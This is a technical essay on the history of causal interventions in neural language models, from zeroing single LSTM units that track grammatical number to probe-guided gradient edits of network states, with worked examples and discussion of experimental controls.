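# From ablating LSTM units to activation patching: how causal interventions on network states developed

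## What it means to intervene on a network's state

A neural network computes its output from its input in steps, and each step produces numbers, called activations, that later steps use. To intervene on a network is to set some of these numbers during a run and let the rest of the computation continue. Researchers do this to learn whether the output depends on something the activations encode. They compare the edited run with an ordinary run on the same input, and any difference in the output comes from the edit. The technique is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers developed it largely on language models, first on recurrent networks around 2018 and then, from 2020, on transformers, the architecture behind today's AI assistants.

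### Two kinds of language model

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The network first computes a score for each word, the word's logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. If z(w) is the logit of word w, its probability is

p(w) = exp z(w) / Σ exp z(v),

where the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. After "the boys near the car", a good model gives "greet" a higher probability than "greets". (Current models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For short common words the difference seldom matters.)

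An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, goes through a text one word at a time. It carries two vectors from each word to the next. The cell state c serves as its memory. The hidden state h is a filtered version of that memory, which feeds into the next step and, in the top layer, determines the logits. One coordinate of such a vector is a unit, or neuron. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, write the update at word t as

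cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

The network computes the candidate value c̃ₜ, which lies between −1 and 1, from the current word and the previous hidden state. At every word it also computes new values between 0 and 1 for the three gates f, i and o. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell value is kept, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the result passes into the hidden state.

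Suppose a unit has f = 0, i = 1 and a candidate of 0.9 at "boys", so its cell value becomes 0.9. If f = 1 and i = 0 at each of the words "near the car", the cell value stays at 0.9. If the output gate is 1 at "car", when the network has to predict the verb, then h = tanh(0.9), or about 0.72. In principle, a single unit can therefore hold a fact about the subject across a gap of any length.

A transformer has no state that it hands from word to word. It keeps a vector at every token position and revises all of these vectors layer by layer. The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a standard layer as two additions to the residual stream r:

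r′ = r + Attention(r)

r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

The attention step has several heads working in parallel and is the only step that moves information between positions. Each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately and also adds its output to the stream. The stream after the last layer therefore equals the initial word vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs at that position. Barez and colleagues leave out the rescaling steps, which complicate the sum slightly. The model computes the logits for the next word from the final vector at the last position.

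A researcher can intervene on these networks in many places, editing a single unit, the output of one attention head, or the whole residual stream vector at a chosen layer and position. GPT-2 Small, one of the transformers that Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues studied in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and a residual stream of 768 numbers per position.

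### The agreement task and its scores

Subject-verb agreement is a test that recurs through most of this history. An English present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, even when other words come between them. In "the boys near the car greet", the subject "boys" is plural, but the noun nearest the verb, "car", is singular. Such a noun is called an attractor. Matching the verb to it would give the incorrect form "greets".

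Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested neural networks on subject-verb agreement. The network receives a sentence up to the verb and has to choose whether the verb is singular or plural. The researchers collected about 1.35 million cases from Wikipedia, most of which were easy. Even a baseline network that received only the common nouns, in order, erred in just 4.2% of cases. An LSTM trained for the task erred in 0.83%. When the subject was singular and the last noun before the verb was plural, the LSTM's error rate rose to 6.5%. With four attractors, meaning nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number, the rate reached 17.6%. The noun-only baseline erred in 46.4% of cases with attractors, which is why later experimenters concentrate on them. An LSTM trained only to predict the next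 word did worse than chance on the harder sentences.

In 2018 Gulordava and colleagues released a better language model, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units that had learned from Wikipedia text without any special training in agreement. They reported that it picked the right verb form in 81% of English test sentences with at least three words between subject and verb. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues got 78.1% when they repeated the test in *Under the Hood* (2018). Their team and Lakretz's then studied how this LSTM worked internally.

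Lakretz and colleagues recount that some researchers thought LSTM networks had learned syntax, while others suspected a shortcut, such as matching the verb's number to the first noun in the sentence. After "the boys near the car", both methods produce the plural verb "greet". Accuracy on sentences like this can't show which method a network uses, which gave researchers a reason to examine its internal state.

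Researchers still use the subject-verb agreement task, now with transformers as well as LSTMs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", with "have" and "has" as the candidate verbs. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) covers six transformers on 1,200 prompts of the type "The key to the cabinets". The models range from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion.

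Researchers score the task in three main ways. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the correct verb form gets a higher probability than the wrong one. The probability ratio divides one of these probabilities by the other. The logit difference subtracts the wrong form's logit from the correct form's. If "greet" has probability 0.03 and "greets" 0.01, the sentence counts as correct, the ratio is 3 and the logit difference is about 1.1. The last two numbers carry the same information for any one sentence, because the softmax denominator cancels:

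z(greet) − z(greets) = log [ p(greet) / p(greets) ].

All three scores would be the same if the probabilities were 0.0003 and 0.0001, because they measure only how probable the two verb forms are relative to each other, not whether either is likely under the model.

The ratio and the logit difference behave differently when averaged over many sentences. A few sentences with enormous ratios can dominate an average of ratios, and taking logarithms first reduces their influence. Papers also differ on which probability goes in the numerator. Finlayson and colleagues divide the wrong form's probability by the right form's, so a value below 1 means the model favors the right form.

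Accuracy can even fall while a graded score rises. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked the "agreement gap", the average log-probability ratio between the two verb forms, as a transformer called Pythia-1b trained. Between step 2,000 and the final step, 143,000, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8% while the gap grew from 3.21 to 3.48, which means the typical ratio in favour of the right verb rose from about 25 to about 32. Their accuracy measure is also stricter than the usual one, since a pair of sentences counts only if the model gets both the singular and the plural sentence right. Very early in training, their models always favoured singular verbs, so paired accuracy stayed below 2%, although counting each sentence separately would have put it near 50%.

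A graded score can capture effects of an intervention that accuracy misses. An edit that cuts a logit difference from 3 to 1 has a large effect, but accuracy does not change because the difference is still positive.

### Readable information and used information

Before interventions became common, researchers usually studied a network's internal states by training a probe on them. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as whether the subject is plural, from the activations alone. The network's own weights stay fixed. The common linear probe predicts g(W·h + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are learned, and g turns the result into a class. The early LSTM papers call probes diagnostic classifiers. Giulianelli and colleagues reasoned that a probe's clearly better-than-chance accuracy on new sentences is evidence that the LSTM computes or keeps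 track of the property.

That inference goes too far if it means that the network also uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained sentence encoders, some of them built on LSTMs, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one set of encoders, they kept only training examples in which both sentences had singular subjects, so subject number could not help with the judgement. A probe on one of these encoders still recovered subject number with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for an encoder trained on the same amount of unfiltered data. Chance accuracy was 50%.

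Their filter relied on automatic parsing, and its labels for subject number matched those of an established benchmark only 88% of the time, so some plural subjects probably slipped through. But Ravichander and colleagues also built synthetic tasks in which the property varied at random with respect to the right answer, and the encoders still encoded it well above chance. Some of this unneeded information comes from the ready-made word vectors with which many networks begin training. When the same type of encoder started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for subject number dropped from 71.8% to 67.5%, so the ready-made vectors account for only part of the effect.

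A toy network shows why no probe can identify which units affect the output. The network has two units, u₁ and u₂, which both equal +1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular. The logit of the plural verb minus the logit of the singular verb is 2u₁ + 0u₂, so the output depends only on u₁. A probe on either unit predicts the subject's number perfectly. A probe on both units works equally well whether it puts all its weight on one unit or splits it evenly, so its weights do not show which unit the output depends on.

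Stricter probing standards don't help in this case either. Barez and colleagues describe a check due to Hewitt and Liang, in which researchers also train the probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real property. This guards against a probe so flexible that it could learn almost anything. In the toy network, the probe is already as simple as possible and the information really is present in u₂, but the rest of the network doesn't use it.

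Changing the units separates them at once. Each row below is a run on a sentence with a plural subject.

| Edit during the run | u₁ | u₂ | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Set u₁ to zero | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Set u₂ to zero | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| Give u₁ its value from a singular sentence | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Give u₂ its value from a singular sentence | +1 | −1 | +2 |

In a real network, if the output could draw on either unit, removing one might change nothing even though the network normally uses both. Barez and colleagues warn that when an experiment erases a property from a network's state, unchanged behaviour does not prove that the property was unused.

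### Base runs and source runs

An intervention needs an input x, a set S of activations to change, new values v to put there, and a score M for the output. Its effect is the difference

M(ordinary run on x) − M(run on x with S set to v).

Everything computed before the edit stays the same, and the network computes everything that depends on the edited activations from their new values. In an LSTM, a change to the cell state at "boys" can affect how the network processes every later word. In a transformer, a change at one layer and position can affect only later layers, at that position and the ones after it.

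The simplest choice for the values v is zero, as when Lakretz and colleagues switched off one LSTM unit at a time. A less arbitrary choice is the activation's average over many sentences. The values can also come from a second run of the same network on a different input. This second run is called the source run, and the run that the researcher edits is called the base run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the base run the destination. To study agreement, a researcher could run the network on "the boy near the car" as the source and save its activations, then run it on "the boys near the car" as the base and overwrite one activation with its saved value. The researcher would then measure how far the logit difference between "greet" and "greets" has moved towards the singular. The two inputs differ only in the number of the subject, so overwriting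 an activation that does not vary with that number has no effect, even if the activation is important for other purposes.

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) date the first hints of the current wave of intervention research to 2017 and 2018, and cite Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a trained probe to alter an LSTM's state. The approach became more popular in 2020, when Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, to score neurons and attention heads by their causal importance. The same line of work includes copying activations between runs and restricting the copy to chosen paths through a transformer.

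As these methods developed, researchers changed the replacement value, the quantity they calculate from the outputs, and the size of the piece they edit. They carried over some assumptions with much less discussion. Researchers who edit a state assume that the network goes on computing from it much as it would from a natural one. Those who edit one component at a time, on sentences chosen for the purpose, also assume that the result is evidence about the component's role in ordinary text.

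## Zeroing single units in an LSTM language model

Neuroscientists were damaging brains to study them long before anyone tried the same method on a language model. A recording can show that a brain region is active while an animal performs a task, but not that the animal needs the region to perform it. If the animal can no longer perform the task after the region is removed, that is evidence that it needs the region. Researchers studying artificial neural networks borrowed this reasoning, along with the word "ablation". *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites work on newborn cats in which damage to the cochlea revealed how early in life the brain begins to compare sounds from the two ears.

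### Lesions, pruning and forced units

Hinton and Shallice (1991) lesioned a recurrent network trained to map the spelling of words to their meanings. Patients with deep dyslexia, an acquired reading disorder, make both visual errors and semantic errors, such as reading "river" as "ocean". The damaged network made both kinds of error too, as Plaut and Shallice recount in *Deep Dyslexia* (1993). Hinton and Shallice used the network as a model of a damaged brain to explain the patients' errors.

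In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, had turned the same idea on the network itself. They wanted to prune units that a network did not need, partly to make it smaller and partly to understand it. They defined the relevance of unit i as

ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i),

where E is the network's error on its training data. Calculating this exactly takes a full pass through the data for every unit. To save time, they multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient, which is 1 in normal operation and 0 when the unit is gone, and estimated relevance from the derivative of the error with respect to that coefficient.

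One of their tests used a network with four inputs, where only the first determined the right answer. The others had correlations of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with it. After training, the connection weights followed the correlations: 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. The relevance of the first input was 5.36, while that of the other three was close to zero, so the network hardly depended on the second input despite its sizeable weight.

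Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the method to networks that process language. They set one coordinate of a word vector or hidden layer to zero and measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. With 50-dimensional GloVe word vectors, coordinate 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, coordinate 26 became dominant. When they removed both and retrained again, performance did not drop, so a trained network can depend heavily on a coordinate that it could have been trained to do without.

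Researchers also set units to chosen values. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict Amazon product reviews one byte at a time. One unit tracked whether the text was favourable. A threshold on this unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units. When the researchers held the unit at +1 during generation, the model wrote praise. At −1 it wrote mostly complaints, though one of these samples opens with "Great little item." The experiment shows that the unit's value can steer the output, but testing whether the model would fail without the unit would require removing it.

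In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues both zeroed neurons and set them to chosen values in LSTMs that translated from English. They ranked the 500 neurons in the top layer of the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, by how closely each one correlated with some neuron in separately trained models. For English to Spanish, zeroing the top 50 lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3.

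Next, they set neurons to values calculated from the neurons' average activations for, for example, past and present verbs. By changing a single neuron, they turned 67% of past-tense verbs in the Spanish output into present-tense ones, and 49% in the other direction. Grammatical number and gender were harder to control. Even when they changed five neurons, they succeeded in only 37% of cases for number and 21% for gender. They suspected that the network spreads these properties over more neurons.

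### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz and colleagues then tested the 1,300 units in the two-layer LSTM from Gulordava's team. They found that two of these units are crucial for grammatical number.

The test sentences came from seven templates. The easiest gave sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", and others placed one or more adverbs before the verb. In the harder ones, a phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "the boy near Pat greets" or "the boy near the car greets". Lakretz and colleagues filled the templates from short word lists, including 20 nouns and 15 verbs, chosen so that every combination would make sense. They independently varied whether the subject and any second common noun were singular or plural, and generated 600 sentences for each singular/plural combination.

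They then fixed each unit's activation at zero, one unit at a time, and measured accuracy on all the sentences each time. Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, had by far the largest effects. The table gives accuracies in percent. A dash means a drop of less than ten points.

| Sentence type | Subject | Second noun | Unedited | 776 at zero | 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | plural | singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
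| the boys near the cars greet | plural | plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | singular | plural | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boy near the car greets | singular | singular | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boys near Pat greet | plural | singular | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | plural | singular | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | singular | plural | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
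| Linzen's Wikipedia sentences | mixed | mixed | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters when the subject is plural and unit 988 when it is singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. No other ablation consistently reduced accuracy to around chance (50%) on the sentences with attractors. Ablating either unit made little difference on the simplest sentences.

The sweep over all units also serves as a control. Zeroing each of the other 1,298 units did not do similar damage, so the effect is not a general result of zeroing a unit. The evidence that the network needs unit 988, the singular unit, comes only from the sentences built from templates, because zeroing it had no comparable effect on the Wikipedia sentences. Lakretz and colleagues take this as a reason to use carefully built test sentences, which can reveal a unit's role when a mixed collection hides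 it.

### How a unit keeps the subject's number

Ablation shows that the network depends on these units, but not what they do between the subject and the verb. To find out, Lakretz and colleagues plotted each unit's gate and cell values at each word, averaged over all sentences of the same type.

In "the boy near the cars greets", the singular unit stores a negative value at "boy", where its forget gate closes and its input gate opens. The forget gate then opens and the input gate closes, so "cars" can't overwrite the stored value. At "cars", the output gate opens and passes the value into the hidden state, before the model predicts the verb.

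The hidden value then affects the verb logits through the output weights. The singular unit has negative weights to singular verb forms, so a negative activation raises their logits. Suppose the cell value is −1.2, the hidden value is tanh(−1.2), or about −0.83, and the weights are −2 to "greets" and +2 to "greet". The unit adds 1.67 to the logit of "greets" and subtracts 1.67 from that of "greet", which favours the correct form by about 3.3. Setting the unit to zero removes this contribution. The plural unit also stores a negative value, but for plural subjects, and its output weights favour plural verbs.

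The real units differ from this scheme in that the input gate is not fully closed at the word just after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number. The delay may also explain why the singular unit's cell value goes below −1. The candidate value always lies above −1, so a single write into an empty cell could not bring the value that low.

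These plots are observations, but they support a firmer conclusion than a probe would because the LSTM's update rule is known exactly. With the gates in these positions, the cell must keep its value. Together with the output weights, this explains how the subject's number reaches the verb, but not what makes the gates open and close at the right words.

### Zero as the other number's value

The gates also explain why each ablation harms only one grammatical number. The singular unit opens its input gate for singular subjects but not for plural ones. Its cell therefore stores little when the subject is plural, and ablating the unit removes little.

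Zero therefore seems close to the value each unit takes for the other number. At a plural subject, the singular unit's forget gate clears the cell and its input gate adds almost nothing, which leaves a value near zero. This conclusion is an inference from how Lakretz and colleagues describe the gates in their 2019 paper, and they do not draw it themselves. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, the follow-up by Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), supports it by describing the two English units as "uni-polar", each specialised for one number.

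If the inference is right, zeroing the singular unit in "the boy near the cars" gives it about the value it would have had in "the boys near the cars". For that unit alone, the ablation resembles swapping in its value from the plural sentence. But it leaves the pair of units in an unusual state, because one of them is normally active between subject and verb, and after the ablation neither is. The network has lost the subject's number without receiving the opposite one. That fits an accuracy near 50%, since swapping both units should push the network towards the wrong verb.

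Zero has a different meaning in an Italian network from Gulordava's team. Its most important number unit, 815, has a negative cell value for singular subjects and a positive one for plural subjects. Zero corresponds to neither, so zeroing the unit should reduce accuracy with both kinds of subject, and it did. Accuracy fell from 98% to 95% with a singular subject and a plural attractor, and from 94% to 75% with a plural subject and a singular attractor. Researchers who instead use an average or a value from another sentence face a similar question about what that value represents in the network.

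### Short-range units and random sets

The English network handled "the boy greets the guy" almost perfectly both when intact and when one of its two number units was set to zero, so the subject's number had to be available somewhere else. To look for it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the number from the activity at the subject of all units except the two number units, 776 and 988. They then applied the same classifier at each later word of sentences with an attractor.

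The classifier's performance was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen plural case a higher plural score than a randomly chosen singular one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the classifier always ranks the two the wrong way round. The AUC was fairly high up to the article before the second noun (the attractor), then fell to zero around that noun. The rest of the network had switched to encoding the grammatical number of the latest noun, but classifiers that read unit 776 or unit 988 alone kept working across the attractor.

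Ten units in the second layer carry part of this short-lived information. Like the two long-range units, they have output weights that separate singular from plural verbs. While the network reads the subject, each unit's activity predicts the subject's number with an AUC above 0.9, but the next noun reverses that activity.

None of the ten units had stood out when zeroed individually, so Lakretz and colleagues zeroed all ten together and, in another test, all twelve number units. Removing any ten units at once might do damage, so they also zeroed 1,000 random sets of the same size for comparison. On all the easier sentence types, zeroing the chosen units did significantly more harm than zeroing the random sets (p < 0.01).

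A control with random sets of units rules out the possibility that removing any ten units would have the same effect. It doesn't rule out the possibility that removing units with a strong effect on verbs may hurt verb prediction whatever information they carry, because the ten were chosen partly for their output weights and most random units have no comparable weights to the verbs. A stricter control would use random units whose weights and activations are similar in size to those of the chosen ones. The AUC results show separately that these ten units carry information about grammatical number.

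The short-range units still influence the choice of verb when the plural unit is set to zero, so the network's 48% accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet" does not mean that it is guessing. These units respond to "car" and favour the singular verb, while other influences favour the plural one in about half the sentences. Lakretz and colleagues noticed, without measuring it systematically, that when the unedited network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units almost always still encoded the right number. They suggest that interference from the short-range units may cause such errors.

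The ten units have overlapping functions, so zeroing them one at a time had hidden their importance. Meyes and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Zeroing two units together did more damage than the sum of the two separate effects. In transformers, backup attention heads further complicate ablation by compensating when other heads are removed. Some single-unit results in the digit network were as selective as those for units 776 and 988. One unit in the first hidden layer mattered mainly for the digit 1, while zeroing another cut overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and made the network misclassify most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s.

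### The unit that may control the gates

Units 776 and 988 have to store the subject's number through "near the cars" and reset after the verb, so their gates must respond to sentence structure. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that could supply information about that structure.

They trained a linear regression to predict, from the hidden state at each word, how many grammatical phrases are still open. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count is 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". The count tends to rise with word position, so they sampled words to remove this correlation. The regression explained 85% of the variance on new data. A small group of units had exceptionally large weights, and they treated these as the candidate syntax units.

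A large regression weight shows only that a unit is useful to the regression, so they also zeroed the whole group and again compared the damage with 1,000 random sets. Zeroing the group did more damage than zeroing random units on sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets" (p < 0.001) and on the Wikipedia sentences (p = 0.024). With a plural subject and a singular attractor, the difference was significant at the 0.05 level in the template with an adverb (p = 0.034) but not quite in the shorter one (p = 0.052).

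One member of the group, unit 1150, had a very regular pattern. Its cell value rises from the subject to the main verb and drops sharply right after it. This happens even if a relative clause with a verb of its own comes in between. Its connections to the number units are also unusual. A forget gate is calculated as

f = σ(w · h₁₁₅₀ + other inputs),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and w is the weight from unit 1150. The input gate has the same form with different weights. Lakretz and colleagues compared these weights with all the others that reach the same gates, after scaling each by how active the sending unit gets. The values below are z-scores, the number of standard deviations from the average.

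| Receiving unit | Weight from 1150 to forget gate | Weight from 1150 to input gate |
|---|---|---|
| 776 (plural) | 8.1 | −16.2 |
| 988 (singular) | 11.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, the values that preserve a stored grammatical number. When it turns negative at the end of the dependency, it pushes the gates the other way, so the number units can take in new information.

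This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the two number units. Mozer and Smolensky had already warned that a large weight may have little effect, because other inputs can cancel it or the receiving unit may be near saturation. A gate close to 0 or 1 is near saturation, and it might stay there without unit 1150. When Lakretz and colleagues zeroed units one at a time in their first sweep, including unit 1150, only 776 and 988 consistently reduced accuracy to around chance. Other units may help to hold the gates in place. The 2019 paper does not report a direct test, which would be to force unit 1150 to a negative value in the middle of "the boy near the cars" and see whether the number units' input gates open.

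### Italian, gender and nested clauses

Lakretz and colleagues say that their key findings held when they retrained the English model with different random starting weights and different settings, but they give few details. The follow-up has a much fuller replication, covering the Italian network and 19 others trained on the same text, which differ only in their random starting weights. It tests gender agreement between a noun and an adjective as well as number agreement.

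In all 20 Italian networks, at least one single-unit ablation significantly reduced accuracy, but none lowered it to chance. The researchers therefore ranked the units by their individual effects and zeroed the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten. For plural subjects with singular attractors, zeroing just two units lowered average accuracy to chance. Further ablations lowered it to about 10%, as the networks almost always chose the singular verb.

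When these networks lose information about the subject's number, they default to the singular. This may be why zeroing unit 815 did much less damage when the subject was singular, since the default was then correct. For gender, zeroing three units reduced accuracy to between 52% and 56%, with no sign of a default.

The storage mechanism also recurred. In 19 of the 20 networks, the top unit had the same gate pattern as in English, and in seven of them it stored singular and plural with opposite signs, as unit 815 does. The exact arrangement varies between networks, but sparse storage of grammatical number seems typical of LSTMs trained on this kind of text.

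The follow-up then used the mechanism to predict errors in unedited networks. If so few units can carry a number across an attractor, the network should be able to track only one number at a time. A sentence like "the boys that the farmer near the cars watches know the guy" requires two, because the network must hold the plural of "boys" until "know" and the singular of "farmer" past "cars" until "watches". The number units already hold the plural when "farmer" arrives, so the network should fail on the inner verb, "watches".

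When the two subjects differed in number, the Italian network got the inner verb wrong more often than right, usually giving it the number of the main subject. It did better than chance on the main verb, even though that verb is further from its subject. It also did better than chance on the inner verb when no phrase separated that verb from its subject, as in "that the farmer watches", where the short-range units can help. It made almost no errors in control sentences with two dependencies one after the other.

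This result adds evidence that ablation alone could not provide, because the errors occurred in ordinary runs and so can't be a reaction to an artificial zero. The inner verb often took the main subject's number, which is what the units were storing. General difficulty with long sentences would not explain this pattern.

The researchers gave the same sentence types to 61 Italian speakers, who also made more errors on the inner verb than on the main one. Unlike the network, the speakers stayed slightly above chance even in the hardest sentences, and lengthening the inner clause did not significantly increase the effect of mismatched subjects.

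## Editing LSTM states with a probe's gradient

In 2018, a year before Lakretz and colleagues published their ablations, Giulianelli and colleagues tried to repair information in a network's state rather than remove it by zeroing units. They used the same English LSTM from Gulordava's team and trained probes to read the verb's grammatical number from its state. Partway through a sentence, they used the probes to push the state towards the correct number, then checked whether the network chose the right verb more often.

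### Errors that start at the subject

Their first probes covered ten components: the hidden state, the cell state and the three gates in each of the two layers. They trained the probes on data from 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb, labelling every word by whether the main verb was singular or plural. They then tested separately on sentences where the LSTM preferred the right verb and sentences where it preferred the wrong one. The second-layer cell-state probe averaged 91% accuracy on the first group and 65% on the second, compared with 76% and 58% for the first-layer probe.

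These probes pooled all the words of a sentence, so they could not show whether the network stores number in the same form throughout. To test that, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate cell-state probe for each time step and tested it on all the other steps. They used sentences with the subject at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6. If the form stayed constant, a probe trained on any one step would work on all the others.

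Probes trained at the subject or the verb did poorly at other steps, while probes trained at steps 1 to 5 worked well on data from any step in that range. The network therefore seems to encode grammatical number in one form around the subject and in another, fairly stable form between the subject and the verb. This is consistent with the short-range and long-range units that Lakretz and colleagues later found.

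In the sentences the LSTM got wrong, probe accuracy was already lower at the first two steps, before the attractor appeared. After the attractor, it fell below chance. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that an important part of the problem is how the network first encodes the subject.

This is hard to reconcile with Lakretz and colleagues' impression that the long-range units usually hold the right number even when the network makes an error. The two groups used different sentences, which may explain some of the disagreement. A probe on all 650 cell values can also use the short-range units, which switch to the attractor's number. That would push the probe's accuracy below chance after the attractor, but it would not explain the low accuracy at the subject.

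### The edit step by step

For the edit, the researchers trained four new probes, one each for h and c in both layers. They then ran the LSTM on the test sentences from Gulordava's team as follows:

1. Run the network up to and including the subject, then stop.
2. Apply each probe to its vector to get a probability that the verb is plural.
3. Compute the error between that probability and the correct label.
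4. Keep the probe's weights fixed, calculate the gradient of the error with respect to the activations, and move the activations a short way down it. The step size was 0.5, which the researchers chose by experiment.
5. Let the network read the rest of the sentence from the edited state.

Ordinary training uses the same kind of update on a network's weights. Here the weights stay as they are and the activations move.

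Ulmer (2019), in *Recoding latent sentence representations*, a master's thesis that generalises this edit, gives the error as the cross-entropy loss of a logistic probe. Let y be 1 for a plural verb and 0 for a singular one. The probe's probability is p = σ(w · h + b), and its loss is

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The gradient follows from the chain rule. The derivative of L with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)). The derivative of p with respect to the score w · h + b is p(1 − p), which cancels the denominator, and the derivative of the score with respect to h is w. The gradient is therefore (p − y)w, and with step size η the edit is

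h′ = h − η(p − y)w.

The same formula applies to c, with its own probe. The edit always moves the state along w. The correct label determines the sign of the change, and its size grows with the probe's error.

For example, suppose a hidden state has three units, h = (−0.2, 0.4, 0.7), and the probe has w = (2, −1, 0) and b = 0. The subject is plural, so y = 1, but the score is −0.8 and p is 0.31, so the probe wrongly predicts singular. With η = 0.5, the edit adds 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.345 times w, which gives h′ = (0.49, 0.055, 0.7). This raises the score to 0.925 and p to 0.72. The third unit stays the same because its probe weight is zero. If p had started at 0.95, the edit would have added only 0.025 times w, so the method barely changes states that the probe already classifies correctly with high probability.

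### Three more sentences out of 41

The edit raised accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original test sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonce sentences, in which random words of the same grammatical type replace the original ones.

Giulianelli and colleagues describe this as a very large effect, but the test set was small, with 41 original sentences and nine nonce versions of each. The percentages correspond to an increase from 32 to 35 correct original sentences, and from 261 to 279 correct nonce sentences out of 369. The gain of three original sentences is weak evidence. The gain of 18 nonce sentences is stronger evidence, but versions of the same sentence share a structure, so they are not independent tests. The paper reports no significance test for either gain.

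The edit's lasting effect on the state is more persuasive. When the researchers applied their probes at later words, the edit still raised accuracy, in some cases by more than at the subject. Accuracy also rose for the unedited gates, so the LSTM had carried the change forward through its own updates. An edit just before the verb could have worked by changing the verb logits directly through the output weights, but an edit at the subject has to last for at least three more words.

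They also checked whether the edit disrupted the model's predictions in general, and found no strong differences in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. In their example, "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unedited network slightly preferred "suggest". The table below gives the log-probabilities of the words after "issued".

| Word | Without the edit | With the edit |
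|---|---|---|
| in | −1.243 | −1.268 |
| 2003 | −3.951 | −3.970 |
| suggests (right) | −5.753 | −5.691 |
| suggest (wrong) | −5.698 | −6.436 |

The words before the verb hardly change. At the verb, almost all of the improvement comes from a lower probability for the wrong form.

After the researchers pushed the state towards the correct grammatical number, the network still got about 15% of the original sentences and 24% of the nonce sentences wrong. The step may have been too small, or some errors may arise later, for example at the attractor. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so it does not show how many errors begin at the subject.

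### What a helpful edit is evidence for

The researchers supply the verb's correct number for the edit and then measure whether the network predicts a verb with that number, so the 85.4% accuracy does not show that the edit produced a better language model. When Ulmer used the next word as the error signal, the gradient already contained the answer, so Ulmer did not let the network predict that word again after the correction. Ulmer also tried the model's own uncertainty as a signal, which needs no labels. These versions brought only minor improvements, though Ulmer measured general word prediction instead of agreement.

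An edit that uses the correct answer can reasonably test what the state encodes, if comparison edits use the answer too. Giulianelli and colleagues report no comparison edits. They could have moved the activations the same distance in random directions, used a probe trained on shuffled labels, or pushed the state towards the wrong grammatical number to see whether accuracy fell.

Random directions would probably have had little effect, because in 650 dimensions the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√650, or 0.04. A stricter comparison would use directions that are known to affect verb logits but were not found by looking for the subject's number. If those edits helped as much, we could conclude little about the probes from the gain.

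Giulianelli and colleagues took their result as evidence that the probes pick up features the LSTM actually uses. How far that follows depends on the geometry. Suppose that, for small edits, the logit of the plural verb minus that of the singular verb changes in proportion to r · h, where r is the direction to which the later computation responds. The edit then changes this difference by

−η(p − y)(r · w).

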